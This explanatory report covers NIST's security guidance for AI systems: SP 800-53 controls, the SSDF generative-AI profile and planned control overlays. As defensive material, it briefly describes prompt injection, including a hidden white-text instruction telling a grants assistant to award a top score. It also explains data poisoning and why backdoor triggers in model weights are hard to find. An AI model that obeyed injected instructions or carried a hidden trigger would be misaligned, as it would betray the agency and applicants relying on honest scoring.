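# NIST cybersecurity guidance for AI systems: the secure development profile, the SP 800-53 control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

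## How NIST's security catalogues work and what AI adds

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes security standards and guidelines for the federal government's computer systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). This mandate excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. Companies, universities and state governments use many of the same documents voluntarily. NIST is adapting its general guidance to AI rather than writing a separate security rulebook, so far in three forms: a finished profile of secure development practices for generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content), an unfinished set of overlays that will fit its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and a draft profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

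Much of NIST's general guidance on computer security appears in the Special Publication (SP) 800 series, where its Information Technology Laboratory publishes guidelines and research. A letter after the number often marks a companion volume. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53A describes how to assess them, and SP 800-53B groups some of them into starting sets. NIST also publishes Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which bind federal agencies, and interagency reports (IR), which contain research and supporting material.

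### Controls, practices and outcomes

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), now in its fifth revision, is a catalogue of controls, which are numbered safeguards that an organisation selects, puts in place and then has assessed. The controls are grouped into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC stands for access control, and AC-6 is the control for least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their tasks require. Many controls also have control enhancements, numbered in brackets, that strengthen the base control. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Controls*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, gives the example of AC-2, which covers the management of user accounts, and AC-2(1), which adds automated tools for managing them.

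Control texts often contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, SC-28 requires an organisation to protect the confidentiality or integrity of stored information, but the organisation specifies which information. The blanks let one catalogue apply to both a weather station and a tax database. They also mean that two organisations can both report SC-28 as in place while protecting quite different things.

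SP 800-53 contains 1,014 active controls and control enhancements, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme for cloud services. Nearly half belong to four families: system and communications protection (139), access control (131), system and services acquisition (108), and system and information integrity (102). SaltyCloud counts 1,196, but that figure seems to include entries NIST has since withdrawn. NIST (2025) made the most recent changes in August 2025, when it issued Release 5.2.0 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. The release added one control and two control enhancements, all about developing and repairing software in general.

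The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published as SP 800-218, is much shorter than SP 800-53 and is written for people who build software. It lists practices, with tasks under each, for preparing the organisation, protecting the code, producing well-secured releases and responding to vulnerabilities found after release. SP 800-53 also has some controls for developers, but most of it concerns systems already in operation. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes the SSDF as a common language between software producers and acquirers. A buyer can name a practice and ask how the supplier carries it out.

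The Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST publishes outside the 800 series, is more general still. Its current version, CSF 2.0, dates from 2024. It is a voluntary list of outcomes, grouped into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), which divide into categories and then subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should reach but doesn't prescribe how to reach it. Managers use the list to compare where their organisation stands with where they want it to be.

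The three documents treat the protection of stored files differently. CSF 2.0 lists it as an outcome, in which the organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data at rest. SP 800-53 lists it as a control, SC-28, with a blank to fill in and a result that an assessor can check. The SSDF lists it as a practice for developers, who should store all forms of code so that only authorised people and tools can access it. Most files are clearly either data or code, but a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is much harder to classify, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

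### One system from rating to assessment

Suppose a federal agency builds a website, with no AI in it, where small towns apply for grants. Applicants upload budgets and bank details, staff score the applications, and the agency makes payments every quarter. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37), the agency categorises the system, selects controls, implements them, has them assessed, authorises the system to operate and then keeps monitoring it.

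To categorise the system under FIPS 199, the agency separately rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads information they should not), integrity (someone alters information they should not) and availability (the system or its information cannot be reached). The ratings are low, moderate or high, which SaltyCloud summarises as limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic effects. Leaked bank details or a changed account number on a payment would do serious harm to the towns, so the agency rates confidentiality and integrity as moderate. A two-day outage would be a nuisance, so it rates availability as low.

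A second standard, FIPS 200, turns the three ratings into one by taking the highest, a rule known as the high water mark:

system impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The grant system is therefore a moderate-impact system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) justifies using the highest rating on the grounds that the three objectives depend on one another. For example, an intruder who can alter the system's software can usually also read its files and switch it off. The drawback is that the agency may end up with strong availability controls for a site that could safely go down for a weekend.

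The impact level determines the baseline, the starting set of controls. The *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial reference from cyber.trackr.live, lists 149 controls and control enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. SaltyCloud reports the same numbers. The moderate baseline covers about 28 per cent of the catalogue and includes AC-6, which is not in the low baseline. Even the high baseline leaves out well over 600 entries, which organisations can still add if they have a reason to. These include the three added in August 2025, because NIST did not change the baselines in that release. Since the grant system handles personal information, the agency would also consult a separate privacy baseline.

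NIST's security baselines rest on stated assumptions that systems are networked and general-purpose, that they have several users, that information in them lasts for at least days or weeks, and that some of it must stay hidden even from other authorised users. The baselines do not allow for insider threats or for what NIST calls advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who keep up a campaign against one target. An organisation that expects either has to add its own controls. The omission hardly matters for a grants website, but it matters a good deal for a company whose model weights a foreign intelligence service would want.

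The agency next adjusts the baseline to the system, a step called tailoring. The grants team can inherit some controls from the data centre, such as guards and fire suppression. The agency removes others because the system lacks the component they protect. Where it cannot implement a control as written, it may choose a compensating control that gives comparable protection. It also sets the organization-defined parameters, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. It can supplement the baseline too, for example with SC-7(10), a control enhancement on preventing data exfiltration that the moderate baseline does not include.

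Tailoring lets an agency remove controls from a baseline, and NIST allows it to weigh cost and schedule when doing so. The agency must account for every control in the baseline, record its reasons for dropping any of them in the system's security plan, and have the responsible officials approve the plan. It may not drop a control that a law or federal policy requires.

An overlay is a published, reusable set of tailoring decisions for one kind of system or setting. It means that agencies running similar grant systems don't each have to repeat the same decisions. NIST has long had an overlay for industrial control equipment. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance on implementation and fill in parameters in advance. An agency with a suitable overlay starts from the baseline and the overlay together, and still tailors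 the result to its own system.

Finally, assessors use the procedures in SP 800-53A to check the controls by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. For the least-privilege control, they might compare the list of people who can approve a payment with the list of people whose job is to approve payments. A senior official, called the authorising official, then reads the findings and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the system may operate. Monitoring continues afterwards because staff leave and software changes.

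The words baseline, overlay and profile are easy to confuse, partly because NIST uses them inconsistently. A baseline depends on impact level alone, so a payroll system and a grants system with the same rating start from the same 287 entries. An overlay depends on the kind of technology or setting, and it consists of controls, so assessors can test the result in the usual way. A community profile adapts a general framework, such as the SSDF or CSF 2.0, to one field of use by adding priorities and notes. It contains no controls, except any it cites for reference. Booth and colleagues define their profile as a "baseline" of SSDF practices, which is unrelated to the baselines of SP 800-53B, and add that it is not a checklist. A profile can change what developers and managers pay attention to, but when an agency adopts an overlay, it changes what an assessor will look for before the system may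 run.

### What AI changes

Suppose the agency adds a language model to the grants website to summarise applications and suggest scores. Most of the earlier work still applies. Someone still has to patch the servers the model runs on, manage the accounts staff use to reach it, and read its logs. NIST's approach is based on this continuity. Its page on the AI use cases describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with that of the infrastructure beneath them, and Booth and colleagues write that AI models and systems inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system. They also name several ways in which AI is different, which affect different parts of the process.

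AI blurs the boundary between code and data. In conventional software, organisations protect code through review and testing, and data through access limits. A model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, and the resulting weights are stored like data but determine how the system behaves, as program code does. Booth and colleagues point out that weights, training data and user queries can form closed loops that an attacker can manipulate, and that developers may get training sets from unknown or untrusted sources. A dataset downloaded from the open web is therefore somewhat like a software library from an unknown developer, but security teams have less experience checking millions of documents than checking libraries.

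Plain-language input is also hard to validate. A date field on a web form can reject anything that is not a date, and SP 800-53 covers such checks in its input validation control, SI-10. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a paragraph of English. The grants assistant has to accept whatever a town clerk writes, and it receives both the agency's instructions and the clerk's text as words. Filtering the text for suspicious phrases will help somewhat, but there are always more ways to phrase a request than a filter covers.

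Model weights are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can read source code line by line and find the condition under which a payment is released, but cannot do this with billions of numbers. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex for thorough inspection, which could allow "undetectable execution of arbitrary code". Researchers have made progress in interpreting parts of models, but assessors still have to rely mainly on testing the model by asking it questions and checking its answers. These tests can reveal faults but cannot establish that a model will behave well on a question nobody asked, and a hidden behaviour that depends on a rare phrase can go undetected through many tests.

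Models also change when developers retrain them, because new weights can change the behaviour even if the architecture and surrounding code stay the same. The change-management controls in SP 800-53 will detect a new file, but it is much harder to work out from that file what the system will now do. Booth and colleagues note that developers can track versions of source code thoroughly, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), and some steps in collecting and processing the data leave no reliable record. They advise applying secure practices as far as possible and documenting what remains uncovered. If the agency rents its model from a supplier that updates it every few months, last spring's assessment may describe a version that is no longer in use.

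An assumption behind the SP 800-53B baselines also fits AI badly. It is that some information must stay hidden from other authorised users of the same system, which access controls enforce record by record. If the agency fine-tunes its model on all past applications, the contents of a confidential application may influence or reappear in an answer to someone who has no right to open the file. The agency can't set permissions on individual records inside the weights. It can keep sensitive files out of the training set or limit who uses the model, but both measures apply to the whole system.

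Security researchers have names for the main attacks that exploit these properties, and NIST maintains a taxonomy of them under the number AI 100-2.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. The model may misbehave generally or only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

An evasion attack alters a model's input, but not the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a fraudster might adjust the figures in a false application until a fraud detector stops flagging it.

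In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the replies to build a close copy of it or to recover pieces of its training data. Stealing the weights file, by contrast, requires breaking into wherever the file is stored.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker can type them in directly or hide them in a document. For example, a grant applicant might use white text on a white background to instruct an AI assistant to give the application the highest score.

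All of these attacks fit under the existing security objectives. Poisoning and evasion damage integrity, extraction damages confidentiality, and prompt injection can damage either, depending on the injected instruction. An agency can therefore still rate an AI system under FIPS 199 and pick a baseline for it. The difficulty comes mostly in the later steps, when someone must write a control that works against an injected sentence and someone else must verify that it does. This is harder when the model is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools with limited human supervision. An assistant that only suggests scores can mislead staff, but an agent with access to the payment system could send the money itself.

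### The AI documents and their names

Of NIST's three AI adaptations, only the secure development profile, SP 800-218A, belongs to the 800 series. The overlays, from a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), will modify an 800-series catalogue, but NIST plans to publish them as an interagency report, IR 8605, with lettered volumes. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assigns its contents to IR 8605 and IR 8605A. It assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlays will come on top of those 287 entries. NIST states that using the overlays is optional. The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI, or Cyber AI Profile, is also an interagency report, IR 8596. NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models is numbered AI 800-1 but belongs to a separate AI series.

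On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives the new term the legal definition that AI already had. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. On 20 October NIST renamed COSAiS the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. Documents already issued keep their wording, according to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The Cyber AI Profile is now called the "Cyber SI Profile" on its own project page, though the draft itself still has the old title.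 The change affects only vocabulary, but the new terms are easy to misread. Researchers already used "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order, while the order applies it to all AI, including spam filters. In SP 800-53, "SI" has long stood for system and information integrity, so SI-10 is a control on input validation and has no special connection with AI.

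The table gives the position in December 2026, with the two supporting documents from NIST's AI series included.

| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, secure development practices for generative AI | Special Publication; community profile of the SSDF | Final since July 2024 |
| IR 8605 and its volumes, control overlays for AI systems (COSAiS) | Interagency report; overlays on SP 800-53 | In preparation: concept paper of August 2025, annotated outline for predictive AI of January 2026 |
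| IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile | Interagency report; community profile of CSF 2.0 | Preliminary draft; comment period closed, comments under review |
| AI 100-2, taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | NIST AI series; terminology | Final; current edition from 2025 |
| AI 800-1, managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models | NIST AI series; guidance for model developers | Draft |

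## The secure development profile for generative AI (SP 800-218A)

SP 800-218A warns developers not to use it without the SSDF, the general framework it adapts, which has been at version 1.1 since February 2022. The profile originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump has since rescinded. Section 4.1.a of that order directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

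NIST (2023) organised a virtual workshop for 17 January 2024 to collect suggestions. It released a draft of the profile on 29 April, took comments until 2 June and published the final text on 26 July. On the same day it released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models and a testing platform, Dioptra, which measures how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Booth and colleagues thank the public for "numerous" comments, but the final document has no change log, so it does not record what commenters asked for or which requests altered the text.

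The profile covers model development, from finding data and training the model to evaluating it and building it into other software. It is for three audiences: model producers, who develop their own generative or dual-use models; system producers, who build software that uses such a model; and system acquirers, who buy products or services with AI in them. The practices are the same for source code written by people and by AI, because Booth and colleagues assume that developers should check all source code before use.

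### How to read the table

Nearly all the guidance is in one table, which lists 48 tasks under 20 practices. A practice is a general aim, such as keeping development environments secure, and a task is an action that helps achieve it.

The table lists 21 tasks as high priority, meaning that they are critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. Another 22 are medium, meaning that they directly support that security, and five are low, meaning that they are useful but generally no more important than most others. Booth and colleagues offer these ratings as a starting point and expect organisations to set their own.

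The next column holds the material specific to AI. It contains 59 recommendations (marked R), which are things the organisation should do, 16 considerations (C), which are things it should think about doing, and 11 notes (N), which only give information. A final column lists related guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications from the security community OWASP, and an earlier edition of the AI 100-2 attack taxonomy.

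In the identifier PO.5.1.R3, PO is the group of practices called "prepare the organization", PO.5 is the practice of maintaining secure development environments, and PO.5.1 is the task of separating and protecting each environment. R3, the third recommendation under that task, is that developers should apply least privilege to training pipelines, model registries and other components. A training pipeline is the automated series of steps that turns data into a trained model, and a model registry is where a team stores its model versions. A team could follow PO.5.1.R3 by letting only the training system and a release manager write to the registry. A buyer who wants this protection can cite the identifier in a contract.

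### What NIST added and what it left alone

The profile keeps all 42 tasks of SSDF 1.1 and rewords a few of them. It adds six tasks and one practice, PW.3, on confirming the integrity of data before use.

| New task | What developers should do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor how software performs and behaves in development environments | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
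| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and document which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium |

Five of the six new tasks concern data or weights. SSDF 1.1 focuses on code, and its practice PS.1 protects "all forms of code". The profile extends this practice to data. No other NIST AI document responds as directly to the blurred boundary between code and data.

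For ten tasks, the AI column contains only the note "No additions to SSDF 1.1". Some of these are easy to understand. A developer's laptop needs the same hardening whether it is used to write a payroll system or a language model (PO.5.2), and an AI product can use the same log-management and identity services as any other software (PW.1.3). Others are harder to explain, such as PW.2.1, a high-priority task in which a qualified person who did not work on the design, together with automated checks, reviews whether it meets the security requirements. The task has no AI guidance, although reviewing a plan for training a model takes different skills from reviewing a plan for a database.

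RV.3.3 calls for developers who find one vulnerability to look for similar ones and remove the whole class. In ordinary software this is often practical, because a programmer can search the code for every place the same mistake occurs. But if a tester finds a sentence that gets a model to ignore its instructions, there is no equivalent search for all the other sentences that would work. Developers could use advice on this problem, but the profile doesn't include any.

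### Preparing the organisation and monitoring development

Many of the 14 tasks for preparing the organisation extend an existing duty to AI. The firm should include model development in its security requirements, assign people to it, train them in the threats to models and get a commitment from its leaders. Recommendation PO.1.1.R2 is to choose model architectures and training techniques with cybersecurity, privacy and reproducibility in mind, so security staff should have a say before training starts. SP 800-218A also recommends using automated tools for most of the security work, because people can't keep up with the volume of data and the number of model versions by hand.

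Monitoring falls under two tasks. PO.5.1 covers the environments where people build, train and test the model. Developers should continuously monitor training activity in the pipelines and changes to models in the registry. If a new version appears in the registry on a weekend when no training job ran, either someone uploaded the file by hand or the records are wrong, and both are worth investigating. Developers should also watch for plaintext secrets, such as passwords and access keys left readable in a script or notebook. They should also track and limit how heavily people use the model during development, which slows down extraction attacks and attempts to overload the model.

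PO.5.3, the new task, extends monitoring to every component that hosts a model or its related resources, such as programming interfaces, weights, configuration parameters and training datasets. The monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. SP 800-218A does not suggest a threshold, and a sensible one is hard to set in a research setting because researchers routinely start unusual jobs at irregular hours and move very large files. An alert for every large transfer would soon lead the security team to ignore alerts, so a developer probably has to record normal activity for some weeks before it can set a useful threshold.

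### Protecting and producing the software

The six tasks for protecting software mostly cover who can access the weights and training data, how a recipient can verify them, and what the developer records about their origin. PS.3.1 is a more general task, which is to archive each release. For a model, the archive should include the reasons for choosing that model, documentation of the whole training process, and the versions of the tools that prepared the data. The profile gives PS.3.1 a low priority, but it seems to deserve a higher one given how much depends on it later.

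The largest group, with 19 tasks, is about producing well-secured software. It starts with risk modelling (PW.1.1), in which a team works out who might attack the software and how. The threats Booth and colleagues list include poisoned training data, prompts designed to overload the model, stolen weights and badly configured data pipelines. They also suggest checking that the model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved. In the grants example from earlier, the assistant could summarise an application, but it should not decide by itself whether a request to change a town's bank account is genuine.

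#### Handling inputs and outputs

PW.5.1 is the task on secure coding. Under PW.5.1.R2, developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean up or drop the ones that cause problems. Under PW.5.1.R3, they should encode inputs and outputs to prevent unauthorised code from running.

Encoding is the easier of the two. Suppose an applicant gets the grants assistant to include a web script in its summary. If the site puts the summary straight into a web page, the script may run in the browser of the official who opens it. Encoding replaces the characters that mark the start and end of a script with harmless equivalents, so the browser displays the script as text. It is reliable because web pages have a fixed grammar, and it works however the applicant got the script into the summary.

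Validation is less dependable because it works poorly on free text, but it works on narrow outputs. For example, the site can reject a suggested score that is not a whole number between 0 and 100. PW.5.1.R2 therefore gives developers a reason to design outputs that are as narrow as the job allows, though the recommendation does not mention design.

Logging everything creates another store of sensitive information to protect. The logs of a grants assistant, for example, would contain budgets, names and bank details. SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity risk and refers readers to other NIST publications for privacy, so the developer has to reconcile the security and privacy guidance.

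#### Scanning, testing and retesting

Several tasks cover checking models. Before using a model from someone else, the developer should verify its integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content (PW.4.4). The developer should scan all models, including its own, for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and other security issues (PW.7.2). It should also test them by running them (PW.8). Booth and colleagues list several kinds of test, from unit tests on individual parts to red teaming, where testers play the attacker. After release, the developer should repeat the scans and tests frequently, mostly by automated means, and audit the models from time to time (RV.1.2).

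PW.8.2.R2 recommends retesting whenever developers retrain a model or add new data sources. In conventional software, a programmer who changes the date function can usually work out which other functions depend on it and test those. But fine-tuning a model on grant applications may also change how it responds to a medical question, so it is safest to rerun all the tests. This supports the suggestion to automate tests inside the development pipeline (PW.8.1.C1). The recommendation doesn't mention changes to the standing instructions a product gives its model or to the tools the model can use. Both can change a product's behaviour as much as new data does, so a careful developer would also retest after those changes.

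PW.4.1.C1 suggests considering an existing model instead of creating a new one. In ordinary software, reusing a widely used component is sound practice because many people have already checked it. This reasoning applies only partly to models. Thousands of users may have found a popular model's obvious faults but missed a hidden one, and a developer who fine-tunes the model changes what those users checked.

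### Responding to vulnerabilities and rolling back

The last group has nine tasks. Developers should tell the producers and acquirers who use a model how to report problems, and should check vulnerability and incident databases for news about AI, including the machine-learning libraries they use. Their disclosure policy should cover vulnerabilities in models, and they should explain a model's inherent limitations to its users.

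Generative AI differs most from ordinary software when a developer has to fix a flaw. A programmer can often repair code by changing a few lines and releasing an update the same week, but fixing a model may require new data, new training and a new round of tests. RV.2.2 therefore recommends that developers account for the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan a response. It also recommends setting criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version and its components, with a process for doing each. It further suggests being ready to stop using the model at any time and to continue by other means until the risk is under control.

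Booth and colleagues do not propose specific criteria. The agency might decide to switch off the grants assistant if one applicant's text appears in another's summary, and to return to the previous version if scores on a fixed group of old applications shift by more than a set amount. Setting these limits beforehand matters because the people who built the product will have strong reasons to keep it running during an incident.

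A rollback also requires the developer to have kept the earlier weights, along with the filters, instructions and settings that worked with them, because a filter tuned to the new model may fail on the old one. RV.2.2 has a high priority, but it relies on the archive in PS.3.1, which has a low priority. A developer who works through the list in order of priority could therefore have rollback criteria in place before there is a usable earlier version to restore.

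### A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model

Suppose the agency buys its grants assistant from a software firm instead of building it. The firm made the assistant by downloading a model with published weights and fine-tuning it on several thousand old applications. Under the profile, the model's original developer is a model producer, the firm is a system producer and the agency is an acquirer. Because the profile counts fine-tuning as model development, the firm also has a model producer's tasks.

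The table does not assign tasks to particular audiences. Booth and colleagues expect the parties to share responsibility and suggest an agreement specifying who performs each task and how each party will attest to it. A reasonable division would look like this.

| Task | Original developer | Firm | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1, analysing data | Checks the original training data | Checks the old applications it uses for fine-tuning | Confirms that the firm may use them |
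| PS.2.1, verifying releases | Publishes hashes or signatures for the weights | Does the same for its own version | Checks them on delivery |
| PW.4.4, checking acquired components | Checks any outside datasets it uses | Verifies, scans and tests the downloaded model | Asks for the results |
| PW.5.1, inputs and outputs | Documents known weaknesses | Builds the logging, validation and encoding | Tells the firm what a valid output looks like |
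| PW.8.2, testing | Tests the original model | Tests again after every round of fine-tuning | Tries the product on its own cases |
| RV.2.2, stopping and rolling back | Announces serious flaws | Sets criteria and keeps earlier versions | Keeps a way to work without the assistant |

The first column is the weakest, because the firm downloaded the weights under a standard licence and has no contract with the original developer. The firm can't require the developer to describe its training data or to warn anyone about a flaw. If the developer doesn't volunteer something, the firm has to find it out for itself or record it as unknown. A firm that pays for access to a commercial model can negotiate, although a small customer will win few concessions from a large supplier.

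Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in the original model eight months later. The firm has kept its last four versions, but all four are fine-tuned from the same weights and probably share the flaw, so rolling back would probably not help. The firm can move to a different model, which means repeating the fine-tuning and the tests, or it can try to block the flaw with a filter. In the meantime the agency's staff go back to reading the applications themselves, which is possible only if the agency still has enough staff who know how.

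### Where the guidance runs out

Deployment and operation are outside the profile's scope, as they are in the SSDF. But RV.1.1.R1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect problems, which for a released model can only happen while it is in use. The profile does not cover who reads those logs, how long to keep them, or who may connect the model to another system. An agency could confirm that its supplier performed all 48 tasks and still know little about how to run the product safely. Guidance on safe operation falls under SP 800-53 and the overlays NIST is preparing for it.

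The profile also gives little guidance on how to carry out its tasks. Booth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that NIST was considering adding a column of implementation examples, but NIST has not added one. The gap is tolerable for the tasks taken over from SSDF 1.1, because that framework has its own examples. Its examples for PS.1.1 include code signing and having a designated owner approve each change. The six new tasks, which cover the areas where AI differs most from other software, do not appear in SSDF 1.1, so they have no examples in either document.

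The recommendation in PW.7.2 to scan all models for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors" has a different problem. It groups together tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Malware is the easiest of the three to deal with. Some common formats for saving models, including Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. A scanner can look for that code much as it would in any other file. It is safer still to use a format that stores only numbers and cannot contain a program. The profile mentions safer formats in PW.6.1.C1, but only as a consideration under a low-priority task, even though using them is one of the few measures that can remove a whole type of attack.

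A backdoor in the weights contains no code to find. It is a learned habit of misbehaving when a certain trigger appears in the input, and it consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned. PW.7 is formally a practice for reviewing "human-readable code", which weights are not. A tester can look for a backdoor by trying inputs, but a rough calculation shows how little ground that covers. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the trigger is any sequence of three, the number of possible triggers is

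50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. Even this assumes that the trigger is a short fixed phrase and that the tester would recognise the bad behaviour. A trigger could also be a topic, a writing style or a date.

A tester with access to the weights can use the model's internal activity to look for inputs that have unusually strong effects, which is much more efficient than a blind search. Such methods can find some backdoors but cannot show that a model has none, because a clean result may only mean that the trigger was of a kind the method does not detect. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, which is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to scan every model for backdoors.

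Under PW.7.2.R1, developers are to scan "in accordance with" their own review policies, so a firm whose policy requires only a malware scan can report that it has followed the recommendation, as can a firm that spent a month searching for triggers. An acquirer should therefore ask what the scan looked for. It could also ask how many backdoors the same scan found in test models where someone had planted them, which would at least give a detection rate for known types. This weakness makes the profile's other safeguards more important. Verified provenance makes it less likely that a stranger has tampered with the model, and keeping a person in important decisions limits what a hidden backdoor can do.

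### SSDF version 1.2

NIST is revising the framework on which the profile is based. Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 called for an update on the secure and reliable development and delivery of software. NIST responded with a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. It planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026 but appears to have missed that date. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, was updated on 13 April 2026 and still presented version 1.1 as the final text in late August.

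The draft adds two practices. PO.6, on continuous improvement, has three tasks that cover updating development environments as threats change, finding tools that prevent errors, and reviewing past decisions about vulnerabilities. PS.4, on reliable updates, has four tasks, which include testing every release, sending updates to a few customers before the rest, and providing a dependable way to roll back. Booth and colleagues prefer that customers control when they receive an update.

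PS.4 was written for software in general, but it would suit AI products well. A customer who rents a model over the internet often has no say in when the supplier replaces it, and an update that improves the model for most customers may make it worse for one whose product depended on the old behaviour. Being able to try the update early and go back to the old version would help that customer considerably. The practice also fills a gap in the AI profile, which mentions rollback only as a response to a vulnerability.

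The revision adopts none of the profile's additions. In the draft, PS.1 still covers only code, and PO.5.3, PS.1.2, PS.1.3 and the data practice PW.3 are all missing. Leaving the data tasks in a separate AI document is defensible, because plenty of software involves no training data. The case for omitting PO.5.3 is weaker, because any developer would benefit from monitoring its development environments. The draft lists continuous monitoring of those environments as an optional example under PO.5.1, whereas the AI profile makes it a high-priority task. The draft also has no priority ratings and does not include SP 800-218A in its references.

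The AI profile reuses a retired practice number, PW.3, for the integrity of training data. In the original SSDF of 2020, PW.3 covered third-party software, but NIST merged that practice into others in 2021 and retired the number. The original PW.3.1 was the task of telling suppliers about security requirements. That task is now PO.1.3, and the 1.2 draft still labels it "Formerly PW.3.1". In the profile, PW.3.1 is the task of checking data for poisoning, so a contract that cites PW.3.1 should also identify the document.

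NIST has not updated the AI profile, which is still tied to SSDF version 1.1, to match the draft of version 1.2. If the draft becomes final in its present form, developers who use it with the profile will find no AI guidance for either of the new practices. NIST also knows of no SSDF profile from another organisation that might fill this gap.

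## The SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems

SP 800-218A covers a model up to its release and leaves its operation to other guidance, mainly SP 800-53. NIST's project to adapt SP 800-53 to AI, COSAiS, grew out of workshops on the Cyber AI Profile. MeriTalk quotes Katerina Megas of NIST as saying that participants found the Cybersecurity Framework useful but also wanted guidance on implementing individual security controls. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment and talk to the staff in charge.

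### Five use cases in four volumes

The concept paper proposes overlays for five use cases, which Cybersecurity Dive lists as generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Predictive AI uses past data to forecast outcomes or sort cases, and NIST gives credit underwriting and résumé review as examples.

The generative AI case concerns staff who use a language model for internal work such as summarising documents. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, the slides of a NIST webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) distinguish models an organisation hosts from those it rents. Either kind may retrieve documents from the organisation's files, the web or both before answering. The grants assistant from earlier sections would fall under this case because its users are agency staff, although much of what it reads comes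 from outsiders.

For developers, NIST plans to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and the draft AI 800-1, if it has the resources. A firm could then see which controls correspond to task PS.1.3, on protecting weights, and show an assessor the same evidence for both. Neither document currently links the controls to the task.

In January 2026, NIST issued an annotated outline for a workshop. The outline arranges the use cases into a series of interagency reports (NIST, 2026).

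| Report | Contents |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone and in groups |

Generative AI was the first use case in the webinar, but predictive AI now comes first. NIST does not explain the change. Predictive systems are probably easier to start with, because they usually take structured inputs and return a score or a category, so it is clearer what a correct answer looks like. Under this order, agencies with chatbots and agents have to wait longest for guidance.

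### From an attack to a tailored control

The method has three steps. NIST first maps each attack in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2 E2025, to controls that could prevent or limit it. It then identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have. Finally, it tailors controls to the use case and to the stage of the system's life.

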